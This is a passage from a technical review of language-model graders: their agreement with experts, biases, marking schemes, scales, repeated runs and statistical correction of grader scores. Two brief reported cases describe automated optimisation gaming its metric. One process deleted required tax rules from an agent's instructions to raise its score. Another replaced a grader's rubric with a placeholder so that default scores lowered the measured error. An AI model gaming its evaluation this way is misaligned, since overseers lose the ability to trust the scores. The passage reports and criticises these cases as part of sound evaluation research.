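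None of the 20 models reached a QWK of 0.70 with the experts' final grades. DeepSeek V4 Flash came closest, with 0.69 when the researchers averaged 16 of its scores for each proof. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best result was 0.53. The next table shows some of the models, with each figure averaged over 16 separate runs.

| Grader | QWK with reference and scheme | Bias with reference and scheme | QWK without | Bias without |
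|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.63 | −0.62 | 0.40 | −1.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +0.96 | 0.44 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.37 | 0.37 | +1.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | +1.46 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +1.94 | 0.37 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | +2.91 | 0.18 | +1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.04 | +0.80 |

A single run can differ from these averages. When Ospanov and colleagues compared grading methods using single runs, the bias with the marking scheme was +2.24 for Kimi K2.5, +1.35 for Gemini 3 Pro and −0.69 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

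The experts' QWK with each other was 0.76, only slightly above the best model's 0.69, but the gap is wider in points. The experts' scores differed by 0.62 points on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's averaged scores were 1.25 points from the final grades. The reported 0.76 may also be too low. The experts' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 and almost the same average. When two sets of scores have similar averages, QWK is usually close to the correlation unless one set is much more spread out than the other.

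When given the reference solution and marking scheme, 18 of the 20 models graded too generously on average. Without them, 11 of the 14 models tested were too severe. But in ProofBench, the same kind of material made graders less generous. The difference may come from the proofs in Trojan-Bench(H), which are correct solutions with a few planted faults. They still contain much that earns marks, and their average grade was about 4 out of 7. A grader without a marking scheme may reject too much of such a proof after finding a fault, while a grader with one may credit every part that resembles an item in the scheme.

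The last problem of the olympiad shows how this happens. Cupcakes stand in a circle, and the task is to prove that a group of people can share them so that each person gets a share worth at least 1 to them. The correct proof links people to stretches of the circle and applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for pairing everyone in a group with a different item. One faulty version links people only to single cupcakes worth at least 1 to them. If nobody values any single cupcake that highly, there are no links and the theorem gives no pairing. The experts gave this version a score of 0.

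Without the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 listed six major problems with a faulty proof of this kind and gave it an average of 0.69 points. With the scheme, it gave the same proof 7 points in all 16 attempts and called the faulty definition "a viable reformulation". A grader that doesn't mention a fault may still be able to find it. Someone reviewing disagreements can check this by having the model assess the same work without the scheme.

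GPT-5 mini made a different error with the scheme. It gave no marks for the definition, then gave partial credit for the step using Hall's theorem, while noting that it relied on the faulty definition. Its average was 5.62 points with the scheme and 0.75 without it. Suppose three steps are worth 2, 3 and 2 points, and each later step depends on the one before. If the first step fails, a grader that scores the steps separately deducts 2 points, while one that accounts for the dependence deducts all 7.

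Ospanov and colleagues conclude that small models look for phrases from the marking scheme, while larger models check whether later steps depend on an earlier error. Their own results show that larger models do not always check this. Gemini 3 Pro penalised the faulty definition in the cupcake problem but gave full credit for the two steps built on it, and averaged 5.25 points on a proof worth 0. On another proof, the experts gave 5 points and Gemini gave 7 in all 16 attempts. In at least one of those attempts, it identified the relevant algebraic error but labelled it a typing mistake.

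The researchers chose most of these cases because the gaps were extreme, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. The results are for whole proofs and don't include how often the graders noticed each type of fault. Some of the over-crediting may come from a difference in rules, because the experts deducted heavily for faults in basic steps, and this rule may not have been explicit in the marking schemes.

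### When the grader is too strict or the expert is wrong

Graders sometimes score work too low more often than too high. The best grader in ProofBench scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Some of the low scores went to proofs that restarted after a failed attempt. For one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote down wrong equations, abandoned them and produced a valid solution. Human markers grade the final argument, but the grader also penalised the abandoned one.

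In other cases, the grader counted one flaw twice, first by withholding the marks for several steps and then by deducting more for a major error. This could reduce the score of a proof with substantial progress to 0. The grader also penalized trivial omissions. One proof by o3 had a valid approach but mislabelled a point, and the grader treated all the later statements about angles and lines as unjustified.

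These errors resemble the over-crediting in the cupcake problem, because in both the grader misjudged which later steps depended on a fault. Ma and colleagues found grading especially unstable in geometry for this reason. A geometric proof is often a long chain of steps, and the grader might ignore an invalid step in one proof and reject everything after a harmless omission in another.

Graders can also rank faults in the wrong order. In a contract review test that Wahi describes, one clause contained a forbidden 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. An AI agent flagged the term but not the semicolon, and the LLM judge failed it for that omission. A human expert considered the term far more important.

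Correct but unfamiliar reasoning can lose marks too. In another contract, a services agreement, the agent and the human reference both rejected a revenue target. The agent's reason was that the contractor did not control the result, while the reference's was that the target belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. In the university course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, o3-mini deducted points from solutions that differed greatly from the instructor's. But none of Gemini's 64 large errors in *RealMath-Eval* came from rejecting a valid alternative method. Standard exam problems may leave little room for alternative methods, so this result may not apply to research or open-ended design.

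Sometimes the grader or the system under test is right and the reference is wrong. Wahi describes a contract without the required tax clauses. The human reviewer commented that it broke the rules, but a software fault recorded it as compliant. When an AI agent reported the missing clauses, the judge followed the faulty record and marked the correct finding as a false alarm. An automatic process for improving the agent's instructions then deleted the tax rules to raise its score.

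Experts also miss errors. When judges disagreed in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues, it was usually because one of them had missed an error in the proof. A grader that reports such an error and lowers the score will look too severe if it is compared only with the judge who missed it. None of these studies measures how often graders find real errors that experts missed. To measure this, researchers could take every error that only the grader or only the expert reported, mix them, and have another expert rule on each one without knowing who reported it.

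## Setting up the grader: reference material, scale, order of output and number of runs

The material in the prompt has the largest measured effect on how closely a grader agrees with experts. The scale, the order of the output and the number of runs matter less, and elaborate grading procedures often make the scores worse.

### The reference solution and the marking scheme

Ma and colleagues had six models grade the ProofBench proofs with four sets of material: the problem alone, the problem and a reference solution, the problem and a marking scheme, and all three. Each cell of the table gives the mean absolute error in points out of 7, followed by the bias in brackets.

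| Grader | Problem only | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
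| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

With both documents, o3's within-one agreement rose from 49.5% to 76.5%, closing about 70% of the gap to the experts' agreement with each other (87.5%).

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. For five of the six, the scheme alone gave a smaller error than the two documents together, although most of these differences are small compared with the margins of error. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised every model's average score by 0.3 to 0.8 points, which may explain why it usually increased the error. It corrected o3, which had been too severe with the scheme alone, but made the generous models more generous. The near-zero bias of o3 therefore comes partly from its severity offsetting the rise in scores from the reference solution, and developers shouldn't count on another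 model to reproduce it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the reference material. That conclusion depends on GPT-4o, the only one of the six models that does not reason at length before it replies. When the other five were given both documents, their errors differed by at most 0.4 points, while the documents reduced each model's error by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

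Some of the gain in ProofBench came from giving the grader the same marking schemes the experts had used. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme, generated by the same model or a different one, its agreement with the experts fell. Experts and grader should therefore work from the same scheme, and a developer who writes a new one for the grader should expect a smaller improvement.

RefGrader, the system built by Mahdavi and colleagues, shows that a scheme can help even when the experts never saw it. It starts from a collection of correct solutions taken from a mathematics forum and has Gemini 2.5 Pro carry out five steps, each in a separate call:

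1. Group the correct solutions by similarity.
2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Divide that reference solution into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. Distribute seven points over the main steps and write rules for the smaller ones.
5. Look for errors in the proof, both directly and through contradictions with the reference solution, then score the proof with the rubric.

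The second step makes the grader less likely to penalise a valid proof for taking a different approach from the official one. The first, third and fourth steps don't depend on the proof, so a developer can store the results and make only two calls for each new proof.

| Method | MathArena: MAE | MathArena: within one point | Shortlist: MAE | Shortlist: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
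| Matched reference solution, no rubric | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| Five steps | 1.49 | 63% | 1.26 | 66% |
| Five steps, more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 67% | 1.19 | 69% |
| Five steps, points for intermediate results proved | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |
| Five steps, both changes | 1.50 | 61% | 1.36 | 63% |

On MathArena, only the versions with a rubric did better than always giving the average grade. On the Shortlist, only the single prompt did worse than that constant guess, which has an error of 1.68. The plain five-step version gives the safest estimate of what a new user would gain, because the reported drop in error from 2.32 to 1.26 is for whichever of four versions did best on those same proofs. Human graders had scored the Shortlist proofs on a general four-point scale, so the gain there cannot come from using the same marking scheme as they did.

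Lin seems to contradict this, since removing the detailed criteria from exam questions made no measurable difference as long as the official answer remained. But an official answer to a short exam question gives a marker most of what they need, whereas a reference proof shows one way to earn full marks but not how many points half of it is worth. Lin also compared graders only with each other, so it could not have detected a loss of agreement with human markers.

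Lin's experiment provides evidence that cheaper models can apply a rubric as consistently as expensive ones. Six configurations of two low-cost or mid-priced models graded the answers, and then six configurations of their vendors' top models graded them again. The top models' scores differed from the cheaper models' consensus by 3.0% to 3.9% of full marks, about as much as the cheaper models differed from one another. Among the cheaper graders, the answer being graded accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores and the choice of grader for 0.2%. Giving the grader more reasoning effort changed its average score by at most 0.6% of full marks. Effort began to matter only when graders didn't have the official answer, because low-effort graders' scores then differed more from those given with the full rubric.

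This agreement has limits, since all of Lin's models were recent and most answers were good. On ProofBench, GPT-4o had more than twice o3's error even with both documents. More material also doesn't always lower scores. On the proofs with planted errors, most of the models Ospanov and colleagues tested gave higher scores when they had the reference solution and marking scheme, although their average QWK with the experts rose by 0.06.

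### When extra steps help

Dev and colleagues tested whether an elaborate procedure improves on a single prompt containing the rubric. They used four sets of work with expert scores: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 records of AI agents attempting a computational biology task.

The simplest of the five methods puts the rubric and the work into a single call. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples. The list-of-items method scores each item on a checklist 0 or 1 in a separate call, then adds up the scores. In criteria decomposition, a model splits a general rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. The fifth method uses a program called DSPy to search for the prompt that gives the smallest error on practice examples, which a language model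 wrote and scored.

The table shows GPT-4.1's mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale. The fourth column gives the error with the list of items for the two biology sets and with criteria decomposition for the other two.

| Work | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Items or criteria | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
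| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Agent records | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Across all five models, the single rubric had the smallest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and tied for the smallest in one more. The report's headline figure for the single rubric, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to weaker baseline models, not the other methods.

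Half of the exceptions come from weaker models grading the biology answers. Scoring one item at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error there from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, but it raised the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The checklists have up to 22 items, and a weaker model may miss some when it checks them all at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

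Some of the worst results probably reflect a faulty prompt rather than a faulty method. With DSPy's prompt, four of the five models had the same error on the agent records, 18.8%. Different models rarely have identical errors, so the prompt may have led all four to return the same score whatever the work contained. A confusion matrix would show whether this happened.

Wahi describes a case in which an optimising program replaced a code grader's entire rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned no scores, and the surrounding software recorded a 3 for each missing one. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the average reference score than the grader's earlier mixture of 4s and 5s. The program therefore kept the placeholder as its best version. Software that runs a grader should count a missing score as a failure and never fill in a default.

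RefGrader's success with five steps doesn't conflict with these results. Its single prompt had no reference solution or problem-specific criteria, and the extra steps supplied both. In the RAND study, the single rubric for the biology answers already contained the experts' criteria for each question, so the elaborate methods could only rearrange them or add rules and examples that no expert had written.

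Ma and colleagues obtained similar results when they added steps to graders that already had the reference solution and marking scheme. In one version, the grader first decided whether the proof was correct and listed any errors, then scored it in a second call. This raised o3's mean absolute error from 0.96 to 1.07 but reduced o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.25. In another version, the grader criticised its own assessment before giving a final verdict. This reduced o3's error from 1.11 to 1.06 but raised o4-mini's from 1.40 to 1.43. An extra step is most likely to help when it adds something the prompt lacks.

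### Choosing the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, including ones on sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices and summaries. They compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

| Scale | Intraclass correlation, students with models | Average gap, as share of the scale | Reliability of the student panel |
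|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 |

Model and human scores agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale. Having fewer grades doesn't explain this, because raters could give fractions on every scale and 0 to 100 did better than 0 to 10. The students were also least consistent with one another on 0 to 10, which may partly explain the weaker agreement there. The best scale varied by task and was 0 to 5 on four benchmarks, 0 to 10 on one and 0 to 100 on one. Few of the items resemble a proof or a laboratory protocol, so the study is only weak evidence for using 0 to 5 in technical work.

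Li and colleagues compared each model's scores across the three scales after converting them to a common range. The average intraclass correlation was about 0.95 for toxic language and moral choices, but only 0.74 for open-ended chat questions. A developer who changes the scale therefore has to validate the grader again, because converting the old scores doesn't show what the model would give on the new scale.

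Reducing the number of grades has a more predictable effect. In *ResearchRubrics*, macro F1 was about 20 points higher with two grades than with three, partly because guessing does better with fewer grades. If we rescale the results so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect grader scores 100, a gap of about 15 points remains.

A scale with fewer grades also gives less information. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then had graders pick the best proof for each. Experts gave an average of 4.14 to the proofs picked by the best grader, which used the 0 to 7 scale, and 2.48 to those picked by a grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect". Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A grader with two verdicts can't distinguish a proof worth 5 from one worth 7, or one failed attempt from another. The better grader also used a marking scheme and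 combined five runs, so the scale may account for only part of the difference.

The experts' own scale suits most projects, because scores on any other scale have to be converted before they can be compared with the experts' ratings. If nobody can describe the difference between two neighbouring grades, it is better to merge them than to leave the distinction up to the grader.

### Instructions and the order of output

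Ma and colleagues also tested three versions of the instructions for using the marking scheme. The flexible version allowed credit for valid alternative approaches, the strict version required the grader to follow the scheme literally, and the third gave minimal guidance. All three included the reference solution and marking scheme. The cells again show mean absolute error, with bias in brackets.

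| Grader | Flexible | Strict | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 1.04 (+0.17) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.36 (+0.72) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 1.42 (+0.83) |

Ma and colleagues suggest that strong models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. But strict wording lowered the scores of all three models by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which could also explain, more simply, why it helped the two that had been too generous and hurt the one that hadn't. It also lowered each model's Kendall's tau with the experts by 0.03 to 0.05, so it didn't help any of them distinguish better proofs from worse ones. Like the strict and liberal prompts for student exams, these instructions mainly moved the scores up or down, so they are a poor way to correct a grader that misjudges which faults matter.

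The order of the output could also matter, because each word a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. If the score comes first, the reasons that follow can't influence it.

Wahi tried over six rounds to bring a code-quality grader closer to its reference scores. Stricter wording in the rubric did not help, but requiring the grader to give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

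The new prompt matched the reference scores for 28 of 54 code directories, five more than the previous version and three more than the original. Both versions in each comparison graded the same directories, so only directories whose result changed count as evidence. Even if five directories became matches and none stopped matching, chance would produce five changes in the same direction about one time in 16. For three changes, the figure is one in four. In addition, the reference scores for 39 of the directories came from another model.

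Putting the reasons first still makes sense, because it adds almost no work and models write in order, so the score can draw on the reasons already written. In a structured reply, the field for the reasons goes before the field for the score. Models that reason at length before they start the reply may gain less, since they can work through the problem before writing either field. But giving reasons first doesn't guarantee a fair score. The graders in *RealMath-Eval* had to do so, and they still gave too much credit for work that contained errors they had identified.

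### Several runs and several models

A language model can give the same proof a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. ProofGrader, the best grader in the study by Ma and colleagues, reduces this noise by running o3 five times and taking the median score.

| Score used | MAE | Root mean square error | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, on average | 0.98 | 1.27 | 75.5% |
| Mean of five runs | 0.94 | 1.17 | 69.7% |
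| Median of five runs | 0.93 | 1.19 | 77.7% |
| Most common score in five runs | 0.93 | 1.19 | 75.6% |

Taking the median of five runs reduces the mean absolute error by about 6% but costs five times as much as a single run. The mean has the smallest root mean square error, but it has the lowest within-one agreement because it produces fractions. For example, if an expert gives a proof 4 and the five runs give 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the median is 5, which is within one point of the expert's score, but the mean is 5.2, which is not.

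More runs would add little. Let V be the average squared error of a single run, and ρ (rho) the share of it that all runs have in common. The average squared error of the mean of n runs is then

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The figures in the table imply that ρ is roughly 0.8, so even an unlimited number of runs would leave about 80% of the squared error. Some of that remaining error comes from noise in the experts' own scores.

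The part common to all runs includes the grader's bias. Ospanov and colleagues ran four models 16 times each on the 48 proofs with planted errors and took the most common score for each proof. The table compares this with a single run and with their own method, MABGrader. All the graders had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

| Model | QWK: one run | QWK: 16 votes | QWK: MABGrader | Bias: one run | Bias: 16 votes | Bias: MABGrader |
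|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |

Voting across sixteen runs changed no model's bias by more than 0.1 points. The researchers had set the models to vary little between runs, which also limits how much voting can help.

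MABGrader uses its extra calls differently. For each grade from 0 to 7, the model writes a defence of giving the proof that grade. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair the defended grade is, from 1 to 5. It rates every grade once and then spends the remaining rounds on the grades that look most promising. To choose the next one, the method adds a bonus to each grade's average rating:

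average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N)

The ratings range from 0 to 1, t is the number of the round, N is the number of times the judge has already rated that grade, and c controls the size of the bonus. Grades with few ratings get a larger bonus, so one unlucky rating doesn't eliminate a good candidate. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. Ospanov and colleagues used 16 rounds and set c to 0.25.

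MABGrader reduced the bias of Kimi, Gemini and Qwen, perhaps because it makes the model consider low grades that it would otherwise never give. It did not raise DeepSeek's QWK above the 0.66 that voting achieved with a different prompt. Kimi's bias fell to +0.20, but its grades were still inaccurate, with a root mean square error of 2.65 points out of 7. All these results come from 48 proofs of only six problems, and the method needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme.

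Combining different prompts can reduce error more than repeating the same one. On the Shortlist proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores from four of their methods that used reference solutions. The root mean square error of the average was 1.52, compared with 1.75 for the best single method of the four. The formula above gives a ρ of about 0.56 for these methods, so they shared less of their error than o3's five runs did. Repeating a single method brought no consistent gain, with one exception.

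Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. They compared three low-cost language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, covering chemistry answers, health advice, essays and dialogue.

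When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident and disagreed with the human label, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven sets with graded scales, the models also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On a set of learners' essays, for example, the average QWK was 0.38 between Jev and the language models, and 0.18 between these models and the labels.

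Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels, so a human label that every model confidently disagrees with is worth checking. The models may also share a marking convention that the human raters didn't follow. Neither explanation makes a panel of models more useful for matching those raters. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated systems that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and passed the rest to a language model. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, these systems were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest single judge. The vendors' more expensive models made the same errors.

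Agreement within a panel is a poor measure of its accuracy. In Lin's experiment, a panel of two graders was as reliable as a panel of six, and 73% of repeated gradings gave exactly the same score. The graders were consistent, but they would also be consistent if they all shared a bias.

### A starting configuration

The evidence supports starting with a simple grader and good reference material.

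| Choice | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A reference solution and a marking scheme, both checked by an expert and used by the expert raters too | Strong for proofs: large gains in the results of Ma and colleagues and Mahdavi and colleagues |
| Procedure | One prompt and one call per item | Moderate: usually best in the tests by Dev and colleagues, which used older models |
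| Model | A recent reasoning model, with a cheaper one tested on the same items | Mixed: cheap models matched expensive ones for Lin, but models differed widely on proofs |
| Scale | The experts' scale, in whole numbers, with a description of each grade | Weak for any particular range |
| Instructions | Credit for valid alternative approaches | Moderate: best for o3, while strict wording suited more generous models |
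| Output | A list of faults, then the reasons, then the score | Weak: a gain of five directories in the study by Wahi |
| Runs | One during development, and the median of five when individual scores matter | Moderate: a consistent but small gain |

For the exercise about odd integers, the prompt would contain the claim, the reference proof, the five-point scale and a short marking scheme. The scheme would include the deduction for the repeated letter and a rule that a proof in words can earn full marks. The grader would then list the faults it finds, name the rule that applies to each, and give a score.

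A developer can run two simple checks before collecting expert scores. Lin had the graders score a blank answer sheet and a sheet containing the official answers. The blank sheet received zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers received at least 90% of full marks in 285 of 288. A grader that fails either check has a fault in its prompt, its marking scheme or the software around it. Passing shows only that the grader can score blank and fully correct answers, so the developer still needs expert scores for partly correct work.

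Some technical work, such as a new theorem or an original protocol, has no reference solution. The nearest substitute is a solution that a strong model writes in a separate call and an expert checks before it goes into the prompt. If no expert can check the solution, the grader may treat its errors as correct, so experts need to review a sample of the scores more closely than they would for a grader with a verified solution.

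## Correcting grader scores and deciding how far to use them

A biased grader's average score can be corrected if experts score a random sample of the same work, because the sample shows how much to subtract. Individual scores are harder to correct, and a grader that is good enough for averages may be too unreliable to decide which work passes or which of several answers is best.

### Correcting an average

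Suppose the grader from the 100-output example scores 2,000 more outputs of the same kind, and their average score is 3.40. On the original 100, its scores averaged 0.35 points above the expert's. Subtracting that bias gives 3.05, an estimate of the average the expert would have given the 2,000 outputs.

Survey statisticians know this method as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to the output of machine-learning systems, and recent work on LLM graders uses their name for it. If both the expert and the grader score n outputs, and only the grader scores another N, then

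corrected average = (grader's average over the N outputs) − (average of grader score minus expert score over the n outputs)

standard error = √(variance of the gaps / n + variance of the grader's scores / N)

where the gaps are the differences between the two scores for the same output. In the example, the standard error is √(0.55/100 + 1.22/2,000), or about 0.08, so the true average probably lies between 2.9 and 3.2. The 100 expert ratings alone also average 3.05, but with a standard error of 0.12. Matching the precision of the corrected average with expert ratings alone would take about 240 of them.

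The two estimates match only because the grader gave both sets of outputs the same average. If it had given the 2,000 outputs an average of 3.60, the corrected average would be 3.25, and the 100 expert ratings alone would not have shown the difference.

The uncorrected average of 3.40 is much too high, but its standard error of 0.025 makes it look far more precise than the other estimates. Grading more outputs narrows the range but does not move it towards the expert's average. It also adds little precision to the corrected average, because that precision depends mainly on the number of expert ratings.

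| Expert ratings | Standard error, experts alone | Standard error with 2,000 grader scores |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The same correction works for the share of outputs that pass. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the correction is unbiased for yes-or-no verdicts at any sample size. But it does not always add much precision. At a pass mark of 4, the grader passes 52 of the 100 outputs and the expert passes 35. If the grader also passes 52% of the 2,000, the corrected pass rate is 35%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. With the expert ratings alone, the standard error is 4.8 points, so the 2,000 grader verdicts add very little precision here.

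*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the grader's scores a weight, λ (lambda):

corrected average = (expert's average over the n outputs) + λ × (grader's average over the N outputs − grader's average over the n outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The method chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. For the pass rate in the example, that value is about 0.5, which reduces the standard error to 3.9 points. For the average score, it is about 0.8, and the gain in precision over the original formula is negligible.

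Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for deciding in advance whether a grader is worth using:

effective number of expert ratings = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here N is the total number of outputs, including those the experts scored, and ρ is the correlation between grader and expert. With the example's correlation of 0.80, the 100 expert ratings are equivalent to about 250. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 increased the effective number of expert ratings by about half, while a ρ² below 0.2 brought too little benefit to justify using a grader. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert ratings for each system or condition, and the accompanying software does not report corrected results when there are fewer than 15.

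Scores need correcting even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated biased graders and ran ordinary significance tests on their raw scores. On rating scales, false positives were most common when QWK was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group's work looks like a significant difference. A grader with complete agreement on 30 items may still make mistakes on others, but the standard correction would treat it as perfect. Arawjo therefore suggests adding two artificial items, one that the grader scores too high and one that it scores too low, each by the smallest possible step.

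### When a new expert sample is necessary

The formula assumes that the expert-scored outputs come from the same population as the rest, and that nobody used them to build the grader. A developer who adjusts the prompt after reading where the grader and the experts disagreed breaks the second condition, and the grader will then do better on those outputs than on new ones. Arawjo therefore advises setting aside separate expert-scored items for tuning.

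The first condition fails when the quality of the work changes. The grader in the example had a bias of +0.60 on a system whose work was mostly rated 1 or 2, and about zero on one whose work was mostly rated 4 or 5. Subtracting 0.35 from both systems' scores would put the weak system at 2.05 instead of 1.8 and the strong one at about 3.8 instead of 4.2.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, another formula seems to avoid this problem. It uses the grader's sensitivity, the share of good work it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad work it fails:

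true pass rate = (grader's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 32/35 and specificity is 45/65, and the formula turns the grader's 52% into the expert's 35%. The formula allows for any mixture of good and bad work, so the two rates can be measured once and reused for every new system, but only if the grader is equally good at judging each system's work.

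Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction measured once and applied to both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% range of 19.4 to 49.3.

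The correction made the error worse because the grader could barely tell right from wrong in Gemma's answers. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies every error. Separate expert samples for the two models, combined with the PPI++ method, put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. A new expert sample for each system therefore prevents the worst mistakes, but it can't fully make up for a grader this weak.

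A new rubric, task or prompt also needs a new sample. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a grader that accepts or rejects answers after seeing a few labelled examples. When most of the examples were accepted answers, the grader accepted up to 29.5 percentage points more answers than the human consensus did, although the answers being graded stayed the same. An equally large majority of rejected answers had no comparable effect. The study did not test graders that score on a scale.

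### Separating severity from favouritism

A grader might be generous to everyone, favour one company's models or reward long answers. Subtracting its average bias doesn't show which of these caused it. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression model from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates these effects together.

The model assumes that each output has a position, φ (phi), on a hidden continuous scale. Cutpoints divide this scale into grades. If c₃ is the cutpoint between 3 and 4, the probability of a score of 3 or less is

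P(score ≤ 3) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₃ − φ))

and the other cutpoints work in the same way. The data determine where the cutpoints lie, so the grades don't have to be equally wide, which suits an ordinal scale. The position is a sum of separate effects:

φ = overall level + grader's generosity + quality of the system + grader's favour towards that system + effect of length

If c₃ is 0.5 and an output's position is 0 when an expert grades it, the output has a 38% chance of scoring 4 or more. If an LLM grader is more generous than the expert by 0.8 on the hidden scale, the chance rises to 57%. If the grader also favours one system, the chance rises further, but only for that system's outputs.

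Separating these effects requires several graders, including at least one expert, to score outputs from several systems. The earlier comparison of three models grading each other's proofs used the same reasoning to estimate self-preference. The regression estimates the effects for all graders and systems at once and gives a range of uncertainty for each. According to AISI, its main advantage is that one analysis can both compare the systems and test the grader.

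Dubois and colleagues also show how to tell whether graders disagree about the general level of the scores or about individual answers. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's average severity from the model and recalculated it. Most of the disagreement therefore came from some graders scoring consistently higher or lower than others, which is much easier to correct than inconsistent judgment.

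All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover known effects but not how well it describes real graders. In its simple form, the model also holds each grader's generosity constant across levels of quality. Many graders of proofs overrate failed attempts but score complete proofs about right, so an analyst would have to let the grader's generosity vary with the expert score. Longer answers may also be better, so the effect of length on a grader's scores is evidence of bias only if it differs from the effect on experts' scores.

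### What a single score is worth

To interpret an individual grader score, a user can look up how experts rated other outputs that received the same score. The table shows this for the 100-output example.

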